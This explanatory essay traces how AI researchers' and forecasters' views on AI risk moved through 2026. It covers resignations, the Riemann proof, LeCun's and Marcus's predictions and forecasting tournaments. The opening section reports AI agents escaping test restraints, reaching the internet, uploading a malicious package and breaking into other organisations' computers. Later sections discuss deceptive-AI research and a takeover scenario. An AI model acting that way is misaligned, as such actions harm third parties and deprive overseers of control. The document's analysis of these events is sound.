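Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8, after three years there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.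 Christiano published his statement the same day, and Hinton's remark to the BBC was in the news by Thursday. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* then reported Amodei's view that "we need to slow down", and Bengio's warning followed on September 16.

They had seen some of the same evidence. Over the summer several companies admitted that AI agents had entered other organisations' computers. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) mentions cases at OpenAI in which agents broke out of their restraints without the researchers' knowledge. Anthropic described four more in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta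 and Google also confirmed break-ins by their own models.

LeCun blamed the test environments. A faulty environment explains how the Anthropic models got out, but not everything they did next. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. The incidents are therefore evidence that current training can produce agents that ignore warning signs, which bears on how controllable AI is. They are much weaker evidence for the power-seeking, deceptive AI that Christiano fears, because a model that recklessly carries out its assigned task is not pursuing secret aims of its own.

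How much this should change someone's forecast depends on what they expected. Suppose a person thinks that incidents this serious were 60% likely by now if advanced AI is very hard to control, and 30% likely if it is manageable. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a 10% forecast that advanced AI is very hard to control should rise to 18%. The other companies' incidents should raise the forecast further, but each should multiply the odds by less than 2, because the companies train and test their models in similar ways and may share the same mistakes.

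There is also good evidence that the speakers encouraged one another. Hubinger's statement was a direct reply to Coxon, although Stanciuc calls it "unprompted". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, so every journalist covering AI had a reason to ask other researchers whether they agreed. Each person who said yes made it less risky for the next to do so, as in Brock and Durlauf's model of conformity. Hubinger also had less to fear from saying that extinction was a real possibility once a former colleague had said it and his own chief executive was about to call for a slowdown.

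This explanation fits Christiano poorly. A board appointment takes more than a day to arrange, so he must have decided to join before Coxon resigned, and had probably drafted most of his statement by then too. He cited the incidents and OpenAI's own forecasts, and did not mention Coxon. The two announcements seem to have fallen in the same week by chance.

It is also doubtful that many of them had changed their minds. In 2019 Hubinger co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential paper on how an AI could deceive its trainers. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI for more than three years. Coxon is harder to classify because he has no well-known earlier forecast. He said researchers inside the companies see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.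 He may have held that view himself for years and only decided in September that it no longer justified staying.

Shared evidence therefore explains much of what was new in Christiano's forecast, and mutual encouragement explains why Hubinger spoke when he did. Both also played a part in the wider cluster, but mainly by prompting researchers to state beliefs they already held. At least five of the six researchers who might have looked like converts to a newspaper reader that month were not.

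### The changes side by side

In this table, corroboration means dated evidence that does not depend on the person's later account of why they changed.

| Person | Date | Old view | New view | Stated trigger | Independent corroboration | Job change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | About 2000–2003 | Build superintelligence as fast as possible | It will probably be fatal without the right goals | Working out how to specify an AI's goals | Essays from before and during the change | None; his institute changed its mission |
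| Hinton | Early 2023 | Brains will stay superior for decades | Digital intelligence may be better, and is an imminent threat | Explained jokes, efficient learning, copies that share knowledge | 2015 profile and December 2022 paper, for the old view | Left Google as he spoke out |
| Bengio | 2023 | Misuse is a bigger worry than AI taking over | Loss of control could be catastrophic | ChatGPT, then thoughts of his children | 2016 interview, for the old view | Founded LawZero two years later |
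| Hofstadter | 2023 | Machines will not rival people for centuries | They may soon eclipse humanity | A series of advances, ending with language models | 2022 essay; but he was already afraid in 2014 | None |
| Turner | 2022–2024 | Power-seeking theorems support fears about AI | Several leading arguments for the risk are wrong | Rethinking what training with rewards does | His 2021 paper and 2022 essay | Joined Google DeepMind after his first doubts |
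| Bengio | January 2026 | No idea how to make AI safe | A technical fix is possible, though not sufficient | His own research at LawZero | None outside LawZero | None |
| Cotra | March 2026 | 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | More than 100 hours | Results for Claude Opus 4.6 | Forecast published in January | Had recently joined METR |
| Christiano | September–November 2026 | 22% risk of takeover, mostly further off | 4%, then perhaps 10%, within a year | Faster progress, recent incidents, METR's report | Probabilities published in 2023 | Joined the OpenAI Foundation board |
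| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report | Forecast published in August | None |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Not documented | AI companies are gambling with people's lives | What he saw at OpenAI and Anthropic | Hubinger agreed about the danger | Left Anthropic and the industry |

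## Why have other AI researchers held their position through the same events?

Most prominent AI researchers did not change sides between 2023 and 2026, although they saw the same models improve and read the same reports as those who did. Two events tested their views from opposite directions. In late 2025, AI seemed to be improving more slowly than many pessimists had expected. Then, on November 20, 2026, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, years before most forecasters expected a proof. Well-known figures in both camps kept their main views. Comparing their explanations with what they had said beforehand helps separate good reasons from excuses.

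### The slowdown of late 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared to an expert with a PhD. Many users were disappointed. Software agents that were supposed to take over office work that year also did badly. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes one that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website. In the autumn, OpenAI staff had to back down from a claim that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because it had only found existing solutions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought those who fell for the claim had been "believing what they want to believe".

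David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, "effectively proven wrong".

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio and Kokotajlo. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, but they still thought AGI was coming and would be extremely dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that typical estimates of the time until AGI had fallen from many decades to somewhere from a few years to 20 years. She thought a lot of people should be working on the problem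 even if AGI were 30 years away.

Russell was already making this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, well before GPT-5. He asked whether we would call it too soon to worry if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. The argument is also sound as far as it goes. Someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving eventually, and a 20% chance of then causing a catastrophe, puts the overall chance of that catastrophe at 18%. Moving the likely arrival from 2030 to 2035 doesn't change either probability.

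A delay should lower the probability of a catastrophe if people use the extra years well. The AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish told an interviewer, "Thank God we have more time". If he is right to be relieved, the extra time should make a catastrophe somewhat less likely. Some of the pessimists may have thought that worsening AI policy offset the benefit of the delay. Kokotajlo, for one, said that policy seemed to be getting worse.

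A critic can also reply that if a later date never makes the danger smaller, no date could count against the pessimists. This is a fair complaint about the claim that AGI will be dangerous whenever it comes. It is less fair to pessimists who give dated probabilities, because events can count against those forecasts. Suppose one person gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2031 and another gives it 20%. If it does not arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the second person, and the first should lose a good deal of confidence.

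Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to test by waiting than forecasts of timelines. If a pessimist puts the risk at 15% over three years and an optimist puts it at zero, three safe years are only about 1.2 times as likely under the optimist's forecast as under the pessimist's. The behaviour of more capable systems is a better guide to the danger. Some pessimists, however, use short timelines to argue for emergency laws, and a long delay would undermine their case for acting now.

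The slowdown didn't last. By March 2026 Cotra was reporting a jump in AI abilities, and Sacks and Krishnan had read far too much into one disappointing product and a bad year for agents.

### How surprising was the Riemann proof?

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. They wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checking programs.

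Few people had expected this so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that the central estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2035 only days before. A month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. Williams adds that superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. (Riemann is one of these, and OpenAI had solved another, on the flow of fluids, in September.)

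A median of 2035 implies roughly a 1% chance of a proof in the last six weeks of 2026, if the chance is the same every week. The forecasters were probably not quite that far off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many people on Metaculus rarely update their numbers, so an up-to-date estimate would have been earlier than 2035, but still not close to 2026.

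Experts had also said publicly that no AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in sight. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked in July 2025 whether such a proof was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not", though he allowed that the obstacles might fall soon. When Claude later made progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* quoted an expert who saw "no pathway" from those approaches to Riemann. That expert may still be right, since Alpöge's argument comes from a different method.

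A few people were less surprised. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether a proof was still several years away, and answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more. That autumn, AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis.

### Gary Marcus and the limits of mathematics

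Marcus is best known for arguing that language models are unreliable and that making them bigger will not produce AGI. He too worries about rapid progress without better ways of aligning AI. The proof threatened his view of how capable AI is, not his view of its risks.

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, then explained why it didn't show that AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. Also, a computer can check a proof, but not a medical treatment or a business plan. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but turned out to be good for little else.

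Marcus had already set the condition about human help in December 2024, when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Brundage list the bet's ten tasks, including making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries "with little or no human involvement". Alpöge's own account partly supports Marcus. In the letter announcing the proof, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says he steered the work to the right setting, but that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but the letter he linked to describes several new ideas and gives an example of one that Claude suggested.

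Marcus cites his own 2024 prediction that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. When OpenAI's model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's in May 2026, Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* included a warning from the computer scientist Cal Newport against generalising from mathematics and coding to other uses of AI. Aaronson provides independent support for the importance of checking, observing that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that came without a Lean certificate but none that came with one.

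Other things Marcus said fit less well. According to Häggström, in September 2024 he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. He also used to treat formal mathematics as a sign of general intelligence. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would not achieve AGI by 2029, and one of their five tests was to turn any written proof into a form that a computer can verify. The Brundage bet also includes this task, and its agreed version requires AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so Claude did not pass it by formalising its own argument. But a system that could write 17 million correct lines of Lean is probably not far from passing.

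Marcus never said that this one task would be enough, so he has not contradicted himself. Brundage wins the bet if AI manages eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage should have been at least 91% confident. An early set of forecasts in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Independent judges will decide, which makes the bet a much better test of his position than anything he or his critics have written about the Riemann proof.

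Marcus's yearly forecasts are a weaker test. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct. One, from *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), was that AGI would not arrive that year. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in any given year would also have expected it not to arrive in 2025. Its absence therefore favours a sceptic who put the chance at 2% by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or in 2027 and, to his credit, that his forecasts would do less well than the year before.

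### New standards after the proof

Some people refused to believe the result. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a supposed debunking that many others shared. More people accepted the proof but argued that it meant less than it seemed to.

One suggestion was that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, granted the point but replied that finding much better AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. Litt had already pointed out the danger in this sort of reasoning in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, where he says that people often judge a problem's difficulty from the finished proof, which leads to "goalpost moving" when an AI wrote the proof.

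In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who said, within a week of the proof, that AI could not be truly creative because no AI had ever come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström points out that AI could hardly have met this standard, because a question takes years to become famous and AI had been doing independent research in mathematics for less than a year.

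The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raised a more serious objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians want a proof to give them ideas they can understand and share, and that a computer certificate doesn't. De Toffoli had been saying something similar since at least 2021, when she made shareability central to her account of how mathematicians justify their beliefs. But Duede and Kevin Davey had earlier argued that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an AI they don't understand, even through a proof too long for anyone to survey, provided that a suitable proof-checker is attached. The two positions are compatible if the certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true but not why. In that case, the objection is about the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to think that the AI is less capable, so someone worried about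 AI taking over can fully agree with it.

### Was the proof a warning named in advance?

Yudkowsky treated the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a success for his side. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works.

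*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a December 2024 post in which Yudkowsky did describe solving the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Häggström, expressed a similar concern in 2024, saying that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet".

The claim about three decades has weaker support. In the older literature on AI risk, the Riemann hypothesis mostly appears as an innocent-sounding goal. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly devised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it in *Superintelligence* (2014). The story is about what a powerful AI might do to reach a goal, and has little to do with how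 powerful an AI must be to find the proof.

In 2026 someone asked an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it wrote a proof. This is some evidence about control, although it does not refute the old scenario, which assumes a far more powerful system. Snider thinks the evidence favours the optimists. Claude worked on the problem for long periods without supervision, did not give up or steer Alpöge towards something easier, and as far as anyone knows did not break into other mathematicians' computers to look for help. Snider accepts that the proof should shorten people's timelines, but not that it should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He hopes similar systems can now work on AI safety. One reader objected that this helps only if the safety problem has a solution.

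Yudkowsky had also warned people not to wait for a signal like this. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argued that no event would ever make everyone agree that AGI was close. The passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) says that people who wait until they are certain will act too late to help much. The reactions to the Riemann proof fit that forecast well. But his earlier essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) explains that if an event would be evidence of danger, its absence is evidence of safety. Anyone who counts the proof as a warning, including Yudkowsky, should therefore have become very slightly less worried each year that the problem stayed unsolved.

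Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that the methods behind the proof work where a computer can test the answer. Yudkowsky adds that AI research is such a field. Marcus lists biology, business and robotics as fields where the methods will not help much, and doesn't discuss AI research. An AI company can measure whether a new training method produces a better model, though at greater expense and with less certainty than Lean can check a proof. Their disagreement depends partly on how much progress AI companies can make this way, and METR's measurements inside Anthropic bear on that question much more directly than the Riemann proof does.

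### Yann LeCun

LeCun has believed for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and that AI will not wipe people out. He has defended the first view with unusually specific predictions.

| Date | What LeCun said | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No language model, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong; chatbots could answer this by 2023 |
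| March 2023 | Models that write one word at a time become unreliable as their answers get longer, and only a major redesign can fix it | Wrong where the model can check its work; disputed elsewhere |
| March 2023 | Within five years nobody in their right mind will use such models | Open until 2028, but going badly |
| January 2025 | The approach has three to five years left | Open until 2030 |
| May 2026 | AI is "still not very good at reasoning" and will not reach human level for "quite a while" | First part hard to defend; second part open |
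| June 2026 | AI companies face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices | AI shares fell that autumn, but there has been no collapse |

The May statement comes from *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (Axios) and the June one from *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture in the same month that LeCun called AI bad at reasoning.

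His argument about long answers is worth a closer look because he stated it mathematically. Let *e* be the chance that any given word takes an answer off course. If errors are independent and the model cannot recover from them, the chance that an answer of *n* words is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With *e* at one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has almost none. If we apply the formula to the lines of the Riemann proof and assume Claude went wrong only once in a million lines, its chance of writing 17 million correct ones would be about one in 24 million. The formula fails because Claude could check its work in Lean, see which steps didn't hold and try again. LeCun's conclusion depended on an auxiliary assumption that errors cannot be undone, and engineers found a way around it. He could reply that Lean is not part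 of the language model, so adding it amounts to the redesign he said was necessary. That reply has some merit, but keeping the language model and giving it a tool is a much smaller change than he seemed to be calling for.

On November 23 LeCun dismissed the idea that the proof had ushered in superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at LeCun's former employer, Meta, had said that superintelligence was arriving and, as Euronews' *We should not be okay with a handover of society to AI* (2026) reports, warned against letting it run society. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, 2026).

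He was already using this standard in 2022, when *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and treated machines' failure to do the same as evidence that they lack a model of how the world works. Companies such as Waymo already run driverless taxis, but those are specialised systems that needed an enormous amount of data, so his comparison still holds. It is a reasonable point about the word "superintelligence", but it does little to show that AI is safe, since a system doesn't need to drive to break into computers or design its successor.

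LeCun has also long been confident about safety. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that machines would have it only if people built it in. In a public exchange with Russell the same year, he said that a designer would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. When he told Forlini in October 2026 that the summer's break-ins were "totally preventable" and gave him "zero concerns", he was applying a view he had held for at least seven years.

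But LeCun's explanation is weaker than he admits, because if good engineering keeps AI safe, the risk depends on how good the engineers are. In the same interview, he complained that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He also called the head of one of them "deluded". If he thinks this badly of the people building the most powerful systems, he has lost one of the best reasons to expect them to be careful.

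His two positions also depend on each other more than they appear to. In the 2023 talk in which he presented the formula, LeCun said that language models were "not controllable". This did not worry him because he thought they would never be capable enough for it to matter. Every advance in their abilities therefore makes his view about safety harder to defend. If he ever accepted that language models could become superhuman at AI research, he would have to worry a good deal, given what he has said about control.

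LeCun has not changed his position, and if he does, the change may not be visible for some time. He has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out, which would put the risk well below one in ten thousand. Evidence strong enough to take someone from 10% to 96% would raise a forecast of one in ten thousand to just over 2%, so he would still be an optimist. If he put the risk at exactly zero, no evidence could change his forecast, because evidence multiplies the odds and zero multiplied by anything is zero.

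LeCun now has a large financial stake in one of his two positions. He left Meta after 12 years and founded AMI Labs, which is developing "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works. The company has reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). But he had set out the plan in the 2022 paper, while working for a company that went on to invest heavily in language models, so he held the belief before he had the stake. The stake may now make the belief harder to give up. It explains his optimism about extinction risk less well, since a founder with a rival approach would gain by telling customers that language models are dangerous.

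### Which defences did each side use?

The table sorts the responses by Tetlock's belief-system defences.

| Who | Response | Defence | Said beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | The danger doesn't depend on AGI being close | Wrong only on timing | Yes, in 2019 |
| Toner | Preparing is worthwhile even if AGI is thirty years off | The right mistake to make | Russell had made the same case |
| Yudkowsky | The proof was a warning sign | None; he claims a success | Yes, in 2024, but hardly for three decades |
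| Marcus | A mathematician guided the AI | Conditions not met | Yes, in the 2024 bet |
| Marcus | The methods need answers that a computer can check | Conditions not met | Yes, but he had once counted such work towards AGI |
| LeCun | The sandboxes were badly designed | Conditions not met | In outline, in 2019 |
| LeCun | A superintelligence could drive | Conditions not met | Yes, in 2022 |
| LeCun | Language models have three to five years left | Wrong only on timing | He gave an earlier deadline in 2023 |
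| Häggström's colleague | AI has not posed a great question | Conditions not met | Apparently new |

The pessimists mostly appealed to timing and the sceptics to unmet conditions, but this difference probably reflects the events more than the people. Forecasters can say that an event that hasn't happened will happen later. That reply doesn't help someone who thought AI couldn't do something it has since done, so the obvious response is to say that the achievement doesn't count. If AI had stalled for five years instead, LeCun would have had nothing to explain and Yudkowsky would have appealed to timing.

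Most of the well-known people in the table had made the same argument before they needed it to defend their position. That is better than Tetlock's worst cases, but it deserves some suspicion because Marcus and Yudkowsky have each published so much. People who have written thousands of posts will usually have written one that fits their later argument. The posts that fit badly should count as well, so Marcus's complaint about the OpenAI employee matters as much as his prediction about verification.

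### When holding out helps a field

A researcher who is probably wrong may still be useful to the field. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. If all ten work on the better one, they have a 60% chance of solving it. If eight work on the better one and two on the worse one, the eight have a 58% chance and the two have a 15% chance. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.42 × 0.85, or about 64%. Yet all ten should agree on which approach is more promising, so the field does better if a couple of them are stubborn enough to work on the other, or vain enough to want a discovery of their own.

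Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) adds that a field can drop a good idea through bad luck. In his model, scientists test whichever of two treatments they think is better and share their results. If an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, there is a 17% chance that the new one will help four or fewer patients in a trial of ten. If everyone then abandons it, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find any bacteria, and most researchers lost interest until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the theory was right.

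Neural networks have a similar history. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on them when most of the field had moved on, and AI would look very different if they had followed the majority. Yudkowsky and a few others worried about superintelligence when hardly any AI researchers took it seriously, so a small field of safety research already existed when companies began to want one. But people who were once right when nearly everyone disagreed with them may learn to trust themselves too much when outnumbered, which could apply equally to LeCun and Yudkowsky.

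Zollman found that persistence helps a group of scientists only if it is temporary. In his models, either strong initial convictions or limited communication helped by keeping the scientists from settling too early. With both, they could go on disagreeing indefinitely, and the group failed to find the better treatment. The AI dispute looks uncomfortably close to that combination, with confident people on both sides who work in separate institutions and mostly read their allies. The scientists in these models can also try again after a failed experiment, but pessimists think that may not be possible with superintelligence.

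The argument justifies working on an unpopular approach, but it doesn't justify overstating the approach's chances. The two researchers in Kitcher's example can admit that their approach has only a 15% chance of success and still be right to pursue it. Similarly, LeCun could say that language models reason far better than he expected and that world models have one chance in five of working, and he would have just as good a reason to spend a billion dollars finding out whether they do.

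## How far have AI risk forecasts moved in debates, panels and repeated surveys?

Well-known researchers choose when to announce a forecast, so their public statements are an uneven record of what they think. Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have compiled a more systematic record by asking people for probabilities, having them argue with opponents for weeks or months, and then asking again.

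### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, including AI researchers and people who study threats to humanity. Participants answered 172 questions, ranging from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. They deliberated in four stages, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

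Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every threat to human survival, and the gap was widest for AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The forecasts for extinction from any cause were 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

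*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion, although both had been paid to share their best arguments.

### Who was right about the first three years?

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

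| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true ratio is probably much nearer 4 than 65.

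The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts' forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was about twice the superforecasters', and both were at least thirty times too high. In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

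Accuracy also had no clear connection with beliefs about long-term risk. When the institute compared participants' scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100, every correlation was close to zero, so the scores don't help settle the dispute. But this was a weak test. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

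In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The respondents' median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were still mostly about right. So people can fear AI without exaggerating its progress, but we can't tell from this result whether these forecasters would have beaten a group of equally well-informed optimists.

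### Eight weeks with the other side

When the tournament report came out in July 2023, some readers thought the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute had already given the arguments much more time that April and May, in an adversarial collaboration about AI alone, the same kind of project that tested theories of consciousness. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

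The organisers recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They matched the sceptics with eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views, then look for questions whose answers might change those views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

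At the start and again at the end, every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

| | Median, before | Median, after | Mean, before | Mean, after | Range, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
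| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and another corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly, while their mean fell.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but their reasons make persuasion a less likely explanation. Three said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, and one of them halved a forecast of 60% partly for this reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and leading figures had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth gave no reason.

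The sixth had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI "takeover". An AI that seized power but left billions of people alive in a growing economy would not have met the organisers' definition of a catastrophe. This person's catastrophe forecast could therefore fall even if they were no less worried about losing control.

To see how far apart the groups remained, we can convert their final medians to odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012:

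$$\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.0012/0.9988}\approx 208$$

By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the concerned group's median. Five independent findings with a ratio of 3 each would be enough, since together they multiply the odds by 243, but the first three would raise the sceptic's forecast only to about 3%. At the start of the project, the required ratio was 333. The groups had since closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but the number of such findings needed to close it had fallen only from 5.3 to 4.9.

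The organisers chose participants because they disagreed with each other. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to take a middle position was unlikely to be invited, so the result cannot show how open-minded forecasters are in general. Selection could also have produced some of the convergence, because people picked for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again. With eleven people in each group, each group's median is one person's answer.

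The objection that the 22 participants were selected for disagreeing is weaker if the question is what happens to people who are already committed. Journalists and conference organisers have also selected well-known researchers on either side of the AI dispute for disagreeing. The participants had better conditions for changing their minds than most public figures get. They were anonymous in the report, and moderators stepped in when discussions became combative. Follow-up surveys found that they could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement that remained.

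### Why no single event was expected to settle it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four of the most promising. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened.

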